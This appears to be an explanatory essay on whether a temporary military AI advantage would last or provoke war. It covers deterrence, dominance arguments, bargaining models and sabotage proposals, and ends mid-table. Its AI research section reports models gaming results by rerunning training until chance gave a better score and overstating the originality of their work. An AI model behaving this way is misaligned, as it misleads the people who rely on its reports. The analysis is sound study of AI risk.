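# Would a Temporary Military AI Advantage Be Stable? Rival Responses and Obstacles Inside the Major Powers

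## What a temporary military AI advantage is, and what it would mean for it to be stable

A state has a temporary military AI advantage when it has turned advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into military power and its rivals have not yet done so. The state might use AI to design new weapons, break into enemy computer networks, direct large swarms of drones or search satellite images for hidden missiles. Its rivals would be working on the same technology, so the advantage might last only months or a few years. AI researchers and specialists in nuclear strategy disagree about what the leading state would do in that time and how other nuclear-armed states would respond.

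Much of the debate concerns AI that does not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. A military advantage might not require either. Sotala (2018) pointed out in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that a system could do great harm with only a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare or biological warfare. How capable the system would have to be depends on how good the defences against it are.

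### Decisive and major advantages

The largest advantage under discussion is a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where it meant the ability to set up a permanent world government with a single decision-maker. Writers on international security have since applied it to states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, takes much the same definition from forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that even sole possession of powerful AI would probably not produce a DSA.

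The hard part of having a short lead is keeping it. A state that is six months ahead has a DSA only if it can use those six months to stop everyone else from catching up, by force or by threats. Under Pimpale's practical test, the leader must be able to halt its rivals' development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and must plausibly have the political will to do so. A biological weapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity might pass this test for a terrorist group but would fail it for a democratic government, which would never use it.

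A major strategic advantage is a large lead that rivals can still resist, inflicting heavy losses on the leader. The leader might win every conventional battle and still be unable to dictate terms to a state that could destroy the leader's cities. (Sotala, who introduced the phrase, used it differently, to mean an AI's ability to cause a global catastrophe that kills at least ten million people.) Between nuclear powers, whether an advantage is major or decisive depends mostly on the weaker side's remaining ability to retaliate.

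### Nuclear deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explain that the central requirement for deterrence between nuclear powers is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first strike. The number of warheads that would survive an attack therefore matters more than the number a state owns. If both sides have a second-strike capability, striking first is suicidal. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates this condition, known as mutual assured destruction, from the late 1950s.

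A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. A countervalue strike instead targets cities, industry and food supplies, and is the usual form of threatened retaliation. A counterforce strike has to be nearly perfect to be worth attempting, and states have arranged their forces to make that very hard.

Submarines are the best protected of these forces. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean for vessels designed to be silent, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have occasionally collided with one another. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one would still face ruin. Britain relies on submarines alone, while the United States also has bombers and missiles in hardened silos.

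Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. Crews can hide these mobile launchers in tunnels or under bridges and netting, and can move them at night or under cloud. An attacker would have to locate all of them deep inside enemy territory and destroy them within minutes or hours, at the same time as it struck the submarines and silos.

Lalwani describes two ways to defeat a second strike besides destroying the weapons. The attacker could disable the command and communications networks through which leaders order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim fired back. The attacker might also combine these methods, for example by using a cyberattack to delay the victim's launch order while its own missiles were in flight.

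Deterrence limits coercion as well as attack. Winter-Levy notes that the United States has an economy about fifteen times the size of Russia's and far superior conventional forces, yet has limited leverage over matters that Moscow considers vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. The outcome of such a contest depends on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. Deterrence does not prevent all fighting, however. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan in May 2025, although both countries have nuclear weapons.

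### A lead in models and a lead in forces

A laboratory can finish an AI model that is good at finding submarines long before any navy can sink one with its help. The *model lead* is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same AI capability. *Fielding time* is the time a state needs to turn that capability into working forces, with the sensors, weapons, trained crews and tested plans that this involves. The *fielded edge* is the period in which only the leader has the working forces. The three are related by simple arithmetic:

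fielded edge = model lead + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time

In a hypothetical case, the leader's model is six months ahead of the follower's, and each state needs two years to field forces based on its own model. The leader's forces are ready in month 24 and the follower's in month 30, so the leader has a military advantage for six months. If procurement delays set the leader back six months, both sides are ready in month 30 and the leader has no advantage. If the follower is the one delayed, the advantage lasts longer than six months.

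A military can get access to a new model very quickly. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a Pentagon directive to have the latest models ready for use within 30 days of public release. But much else has to happen besides getting access. The strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the renamed Department of Defense, orders the armed services to deliver up-to-date catalogues of their data, which a memorandum of May 2021 had already required them to keep.

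Weapons and ships take much longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) illustrates how hard it would be for a defender to adapt in time with the first Columbia-class submarine, which American shipbuilders formally began in 2020 and are due to finish in 2031. An attacker whose plan required new ships would face the same delay. Cyberweapons are the main exception, since they need little beyond computers and access to a target. Perry World House argues that militaries generally gain more from fitting a new technology into their training, doctrine and routines than from inventing it. If that holds for AI, a lead of a few months between laboratories would not by itself show which state would have the stronger forces.

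### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

The delay between developing a model and fielding forces that use it also gives rivals time to act. A state makes a preventive attack to avoid being weaker later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes an enemy is about to strike. Writers on AI often treat the two words as synonyms. The American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities were preventive, because Iran had no nuclear weapon to use and the aim was to keep it from getting one. A preventive attack on an AI project would come while the leader was still training its model or building its forces. A pre-emptive attack would come once the forces existed and a rival thought they were about to strike.

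A rival's greatest fear would be that the leader uses a DSA to end the rival's existence as an independent state, which Patell and Guest call "trampling." Even if this fear is not well founded, a government that believes a DSA is possible and that its rival is close to one may risk nuclear war to prevent it.

The leader could try to reassure its rival by promising not to abuse its position, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise later. Because of this commitment problem, the weaker state may prefer to fight now. Concern for its reputation might restrain the leader while it still needs trading partners and allies, but might matter much less once it could dominate them all. The leader can also have a motive to fight preventively if it expects its edge to disappear and its rival to become dangerous.

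### Two meanings of "stable"

Such an advantage could be stable in two senses. It is *durable* if it lasts and *peaceful* if it does not lead to war.

Spain's advantage over the Aztecs was durable but not peaceful. Spanish forces and their local allies destroyed the Aztec state in 1521, in a war in which smallpox caused many of the deaths, and Spain then ruled Mexico for three centuries. The American monopoly on atomic weapons was peaceful but lasted only from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, although the United States kept a large lead in the means of delivering them for some years afterwards. Pimpale recounts that senior American officers argued for a preventive war while the lead lasted, but that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the podcast interview, attributes the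 restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints.

The two properties can also conflict. A rival that expects an advantage to become permanent has a reason to attack before that happens, whereas it would have a reason to wait if it expected the advantage to pass. Durability may therefore make war more likely while the advantage is forming, even if it would make war pointless later.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

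American companies have the strongest public models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the companies also have unreleased models, including some that their own employees consider too unsafe to release. Public rankings therefore don't fully show who is ahead or by how much.

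China is second, and its best model with freely downloadable weights was 93 days behind the best public closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The gap in computing power is wider. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal) puts the United States' share of the world's AI chip cluster performance at about 75 per cent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. Russia matters chiefly because of its nuclear arsenal. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and China is expanding its own strategic forces.

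Superintelligence remains hypothetical. Segal reports that many leaders of the top laboratories think it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with greater size, data and computing power, though other researchers are more sceptical. Armed forces already use today's models. Anthropic's Claude, for example, supported American operations in Iran. Private companies hold most of the knowledge needed to build such models, so a government that wanted a military lead would first have to obtain the technology from them or build it itself.

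### Four positions

One group of writers expects a short lead to become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. In this view, AI takes over AI research, the leader pulls further ahead, and it can eventually disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. Others think rivals would see this coming and attack or sabotage the project first. Some of them hope to use that threat to keep the peace through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

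Sceptics of both views expect the advantage to be limited and to fade. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against a rival with today's systems, but not against one whose systems were only slightly behind. Advocates of restraint, such as Patell and Guest, think the leader could make its advantage safer by credibly showing that it would not threaten other states' survival, though they do not claim this is the best available strategy.

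These positions differ first on whether AI could prevent nuclear retaliation. If it cannot prevent a second strike, it cannot give a state dominance over another nuclear power, although a government that wrongly believed it could might still attack. They also differ on how long a lead in AI models would last, and how much of it would remain once both sides had to build forces. The historical record offers evidence on whether states with a temporary advantage tend to use it and whether their rivals tend to wait. Much of the argument about dominance assumes that the United States, China or Russia could organise a project able to produce such an advantage, and that its government would trust the result enough to act on it, but both are open questions.

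## The case that a short lead could become lasting dominance

A technological lead usually shrinks as rivals copy the leader. Writers who expect an AI lead to become permanent think it could grow instead, because the leader could use its AI to build better AI. The better AI would speed up weapons research, automated factories would mass-produce the new weapons, and the leader would use them to coerce or disarm its rivals. All of this would have to happen before the rivals caught up.

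Some people who fear a bid for dominance accept that the lead could grow. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (TIME, 2025) warns that rivals might respond with threats of sabotage, but it also says that automated AI research could give the first nation to have it "an expanding lead in both defensive and offensive power".

### Aschenbrenner: months could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of the argument in *the free world must prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, which could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a twentieth-century army would have gone from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic jets and nuclear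 missiles a couple of years after that.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his historical model. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, a technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally one-sided result.

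Once AI can control robots well enough to replace human labour, the leader could quickly build more factories, and its economy could grow by tens of per cent a year. It could then build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner thinks such a state could probably find and destroy even a rival's nuclear forces, but many nuclear specialists reject this claim.

He also describes a faster route, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI research on AI drives very rapid progress. A few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones, and he writes that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive." The leading side might not need new factories if its AI could shut down enemy forces by hacking, threaten enemy leaders with small drone swarms or design biological weapons.

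Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States make a deal with its adversaries, not conquer China. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer to leave their internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted limits on its spread. The offer faces the commitment problem, because the United States would make it only once its victory was assured.

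The Gulf War is weaker support than it looks, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had spent many years building its equipment and training with it. The victory also did not bring lasting control, since the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power and the United States fought a second war in 2003 to remove him. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he thinks the leader could win decisively without any "godlike advances".

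He also wants the lead to be long enough for the leader to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe. A state only six months ahead would use up its entire lead by doing so. This is one reason he hopes for a lead of two years and thinks two months would leave no margin for safety.

### Amodei: a coalition that outlasts the lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a different explanation of how a lead could last. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build larger systems quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits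 in exchange for their support.

As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. Democracies might then "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without an equal.

Amodei's coalition would stay ahead by having more members and more chips, so his plan does not need an intelligence explosion. He expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than many people imagine, because extra intelligence helps less and less when other things are scarce.

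Amodei has since described higher military stakes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" in its data centres. It could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. He suggests that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

Amodei's version depends on governments keeping up the policy for as long as the advantage is supposed to last. *2028 AI leadership* (2026), published by his company, Anthropic, makes the same point by describing two futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and keeps its advantage in computing power. In the other, it fails to act, and Chinese companies catch up or even overtake it. Amodei also accepts that a nuclear-armed state could decline the bargain and remain outside the coalition.

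### How much could the gap grow?

A simple calculation shows why a few months might matter so much. Suppose that AI begins to do most of the leader's research, and that the rival reaches the same point L months later. During those months the rival advances at the ordinary pace and the leader advances s times as fast. By the time the rival gets there, the leader is ahead by

gap = s × L months of ordinary progress

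If AI makes research ten times faster (s = 10) and the head start is six months (L = 6), the gap is 60 months, or five years of ordinary progress.

| Research speed-up (s) | 3-month head start | 6-month head start | 24-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 40 | 10 years | 20 years | 80 years |

Aschenbrenner describes a century of progress in under a decade, which implies progress at a little more than ten times the normal rate. At that rate, a lead of about two years would produce a 20-year technology gap, similar to the one he sees in the Gulf War. His claim about a lead of one to three years is therefore consistent with his assumptions. A six-month lead would produce the same gap only if progress were about 40 times the normal rate, so his claim about "mere months" depends on much faster progress or on a shortcut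 such as hacking.

The calculation covers only the period before the rival's own research speeds up. After that, both sides advance ten times as fast, and the rival makes the five years of progress it was missing in six months. It therefore remains six months behind, as it was at the start. Even if the speed-up keeps increasing as AI improves, a rival that follows the same path reaches each stage six months after the leader. The leader's technology may be far better in the meantime, but the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to stop the rival, or if the rival lacks the chips to follow.

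Theft would shorten the delay. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the weights of an American model, which are the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough chips run it. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, and might even overtake the United States if it took fewer precautions.

The speed-up also has a limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If a tenth of research still takes as long as before, research overall can become at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. If the share is a fifth, the limit is five times, and a six-month head start yields at most two and a half years' worth of research at the old pace. Anthropic has already met a mild form of this problem, because its AI writes so much code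 that human review has become a bottleneck. Shortages of chips and electricity could be harder to remove than that bottleneck.

Faster AI research does not necessarily mean faster weapons development. Engineers have to test a missile or a submarine sensor in the physical world, and factories have to build it. If AI made AI research ten times faster but only doubled the pace of weapons research, a six-month head start would give the leader one year of weapons progress at the old pace. Robot factories would help the leader field weapons sooner, but a rival that had the same AI six months later could build such factories too. Anthropic expects robotics to follow soon after self-improving AI, but does not think that self-improvement alone would immediately change industrial production.

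### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI's contribution to research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

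With a speed-up of two and the three-month gap between China's best open-weight model and the best public closed models, the formula gives a lead of about six months of ordinary progress. This estimate is rough because it leaves out unreleased models and assumes the rival gets no help from AI, although Chinese researchers have capable models of their own. Still, six months is far shorter than the decades in Aschenbrenner's example.

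Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In January 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had complained in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of the subject depended on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

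The gains are clearest where people set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. In one standard exercise, a model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that real training runs would speed up far less.

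OpenAI reports similar results. The company says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (OpenAI, 2026, *Research acceleration*). It aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028, but expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of code and experiments. Its November figures show that agents working without help completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

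Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this that Epoch AI, a research group, ran in October. The group gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to devise a technique for improving a model after its initial training. It compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced this method.

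GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for the extra time cut the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated the originality of their work. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still did not match it, so the difficulty lay partly in carrying out an idea as well as in having one.

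The test was hard and covered only one research problem. Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match it. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been "exceptionally fast". But a state that relied on AI to extend its lead would need it to succeed at such hard problems repeatedly, and would need to know when it had. Misleading write-ups force people to check every result, which puts a slow human step back into the process.

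Other tests point to the same weakness in judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a study in which agents attempted unpublished research questions and showed too little creativity and judgement.

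Two results suggest that the weakness is temporary. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition system as fast as possible. Fable introduced new ideas, while the earlier models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings. Anthropic also had agents research how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

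Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even without good judgement of its own, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. If either is right, the estimate of a twofold speed-up may soon be out of date. But the evidence so far supports faster AI research far better than it supports the later steps, from weapons research to disarming a rival.

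### Turchin: dominance without superintelligence

A state might try to dominate others before anyone builds a superintelligence. Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, examined this possibility in *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018). He assumed, pessimistically, that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so someone would have to prevent its creation everywhere. He asked whether a state could gain enough power to do this from narrow AI, which outperforms people in particular fields, such as code-breaking or planning, but lacks general intelligence.

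He thought the most likely candidate was a security service of a nuclear superpower, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) or its Chinese equivalents. Such an agency has money, computers and vast amounts of data. It can use published research while keeping its own research secret, and it can combine AI with its government's nuclear weapons. This part of the argument is dated, since private companies now lead in AI.

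Turchin listed several ways in which narrow AI might defeat a nuclear power. It might locate all the enemy's weapons, plant cyberweapons in the systems that control them, or design cheaper missiles and drones that could be built in great numbers. It might also plan a nuclear war the way a program plans its moves in Go, though he doubted that anyone could model the real world well enough. A state would probably have to combine several of these methods. The state might not have to fight, because an enemy that believed it could be disarmed might surrender and accept inspections. The enemy might first demand a demonstration, however.

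Most of the advantages he described were not decisive, and he warned that a smaller advantage would be riskier to use and probably bloodier. He expected any decisive advantage to last no more than about a year, so the state would have to turn it into permanent control within that time. To do this, he proposed an "AI Police", a worldwide surveillance system that would find and stop unauthorised work on advanced AI. A state that had won through better intelligence-gathering could convert its existing system directly, but one that had won through better nuclear planning would have to invent a surveillance system quickly.

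The state would also have to know that it was ahead. Rivals hide their capabilities and sometimes exaggerate them. Turchin gives the example of the Soviet Union, which suggested in 1947, two years before its first test, that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret. He concluded that a state would need to see into its rivals' programmes before it could be confident of a decisive advantage. If neither side could be confident, both might hold back.

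Turchin thought narrow AI might make this easier, because a state that reads its enemy's secrets also learns what the enemy can do. He pointed to the Allied machines that helped break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Germany did not switch to much harder codes, which suggested that it had no comparable machines and did not suspect that the Allies had them. But such inferences are unsafe. In the same war, German naval intelligence read British convoy codes for long periods before mid-1943, while Britain kept using them.

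Turchin set out the plan in four steps: gain a recognisable advantage, use it to take over the world, build the surveillance system, and then ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly. He described this as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, but wrote that it "is not what we recommend". He called it dangerous and possibly immoral, because it means war against the whole world without overwhelming superiority and could leave a corrupt or totalitarian government in charge of everyone. He preferred that countries cooperate through a United Nations committee on global risks, but thought this unlikely.

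Turchin nonetheless considered the plan realistic, and possibly the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence. A state with such an advantage would have to choose between using it and waiting. If it waited, its rivals might catch up or someone might build AGI. If it acted on a mistaken estimate of its lead, he warned, it could start a world war.

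## The case that rivals would attack or sabotage first

Every route to dominance takes months or years, and for most of that time the leader's rivals would still have their armed forces, spies and nuclear weapons. Some writers therefore doubt that the leader would ever get to use its advantage. They expect a rival that foresaw its own subjection to attack or quietly sabotage the leader's AI project before the leader gained that advantage. This reasoning predates AI and comes from the study of why states go to war.

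### Why rational states fight over a future advantage

War is costly, so two states that could foresee its outcome should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) gives two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to do this. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and has reasons to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides have complete information about each other.

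A rising state cannot bind itself to future restraint, so the declining state compares a war today with the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears this later peace more than a later attack. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, even if it never invaded their own countries. Russia had no reason to promise restraint, because such a promise would have been plainly unenforceable. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

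Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. The rising state can offer its rival concessions to keep the peace, but only from what it has now and what it can credibly promise for later. Such a deal is possible when power shifts slowly, but may not be when the shift is large and sudden. An intelligence explosion would shift power about as far and as suddenly as possible.

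### A simple model of the rival's choice

Suppose the leader and its rival divide a prize, such as territory, trade or influence, worth 1 in every period. Both discount the future, valuing a share next period at δ times the same share now. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize for good. The rival would win a war today with probability p, but its chance falls to p − Δ next period, when the leader gains its advantage. War reduces each side's payoff by c per period from then on.

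If the rival fights today, it can expect p − c per period. If it waits, the most it can get this period is the whole prize, handed over by the leader as a bribe. From next period the leader makes all the offers. It will give the rival only what the rival could get by fighting from its weaker position, which is p − Δ − c. The rival prefers war now if

(p − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

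δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c)

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.07, so the rival attacks if Δ is more than about 0.08. A fall in its chance of winning from 50 per cent to below 42 per cent would be enough.

This low threshold depends on the assumption that the leader will later give away as little as it can. Powell's more generous condition allows the leader to promise anything that leaves it no worse off than fighting, so the rival could receive as much as p − Δ + c per period. With the same numbers, the rival would then attack only if Δ were more than about 0.48, enough to cut its chance of winning from 50 per cent to almost nothing. The rival's decision may therefore depend as much on how it expects the leader to behave in peacetime as on the size of the edge, and advocates of restraint build on this point.

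### When the edge will not last

The calculation so far treats the edge as permanent. Suppose instead that everyone knows it will last T periods, after which the rival's chance of winning returns to p. In the worst case for the rival, the leader takes the whole prize while the edge lasts. The rival then gets 1 this period, nothing for T periods, and 0.3 per period after that. Fighting now would give the rival 0.3 per period throughout, which has a total discounted value of 3.

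| Length of the edge (T) | Value of war now | Value of waiting | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 3.00 | 3.43 | Wait |
| 2 periods | 3.00 | 3.19 | Wait |
| 3 periods | 3.00 | 2.97 | Attack |
| 5 periods | 3.00 | 2.59 | Attack |
| Permanent | 3.00 | 1.00 | Attack |

A rival that waits gains 0.7 immediately but loses 0.3 in each period that the other side keeps its lead. It can tolerate one or two such periods, but a longer lead can provoke an attack.

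How long a lead the rival would tolerate depends on how much warning it has, because a "period" here is the time before the edge arrives, when the leader can still offer concessions to keep the peace. In this example, the rival would tolerate a two-year lead if it had a year's warning, but only about a two-month lead if it had a month's. A sudden breakthrough could therefore be more provocative than a gradual one that produced an equally long lead, although it would also leave the rival less time to organise an attack.

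The leader has the same problem in reverse. In the last period of its edge it can take the whole prize peacefully, but it will have to start sharing again in the next. Fighting would give it 1 − p + Δ − c per period for good, while peace gives it 1 now and 1 − p + c per period afterwards. It attacks if

Δ > (1 − δ)p + (1 + δ)c

which is 0.43 with the same numbers. At that point the rival's chance of winning is below 7 per cent, so the leader has something close to a DSA.

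A rival that expects this attack cannot wait out even a one-period lead, because it would not survive until the lead ended. In this example, a rival could therefore tolerate a major strategic advantage that was sure to fade quickly, but it would have reason to fight a decisive strategic advantage, however brief.

### When war would cost more than the prize

Nuclear weapons change these results. If c is greater than p, war has a negative value for the rival, which would do better to give up the whole prize permanently. Attacking makes sense only if the rival expects something worse than losing the prize, such as the destruction of its state or the killing of its people. This is why the fear that Patell and Guest call "trampling" matters so much between nuclear powers.

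Taken literally, the same assumption would imply that the leader could demand anything it liked. In practice, a nuclear power can resist by raising the risk of war in limited steps, and sabotage is one such step. A government that would never start a nuclear war might still corrupt a training run, because a cyberattack costs little and the victim might not be able to prove who did it.

### The Manhattan Trap

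*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia must regard an American project as a threat to their existence. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would give China and Russia further reason to think so.

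Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble on a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that Washington would also want to keep the war small. They call such an attack "preemptive", although it would be preventive. They do not expect the rival to launch its whole nuclear arsenal, since the American response would be as disastrous for it as an American victory in the race. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

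They argue that the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations, none of them satisfactory. Its rivals might not have grasped how important superintelligence is, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but something this large would show up in electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough to make an attack unnecessary, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

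If China can steal American AI research, it keeps up and the American lead disappears, but if it can't, it has a stronger reason to use force.

This is a strong objection to anyone who holds both assumptions as firmly as Aschenbrenner does. It applies less clearly today, while China is close enough to hope to catch up. A government might also race for commercial gain or out of ambition, without believing that its rivals are racing. The danger Katzke and Futerman describe would become acute if the leader visibly began to pull away.

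They regard the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and so they think governments can avoid it. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 9, the state would need better than even odds that the other will hold back. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The right choice therefore depends on how bad winning would be. Katzke and Futerman think it would be very bad, because the winner would have risked war and loss of control over its AI, and would have given a few of its own citizens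 enough power to end democracy.

One of their own examples shows how easily trust could fail. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it.

Root (2026) reaches a gloomier result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeated play often helps players cooperate, but here it makes matters worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when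 Root adds the growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse and AI that does not do what its makers intended. Katzke and Futerman include those shared risks from the start, which explains much of the difference between the results.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage would keep every great power from bidding for dominance. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction.

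In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is to be true. In this version, the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur. Russia could take China's place, and might have more reason to attack because it cannot hope to compete in AI.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
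|---|---|
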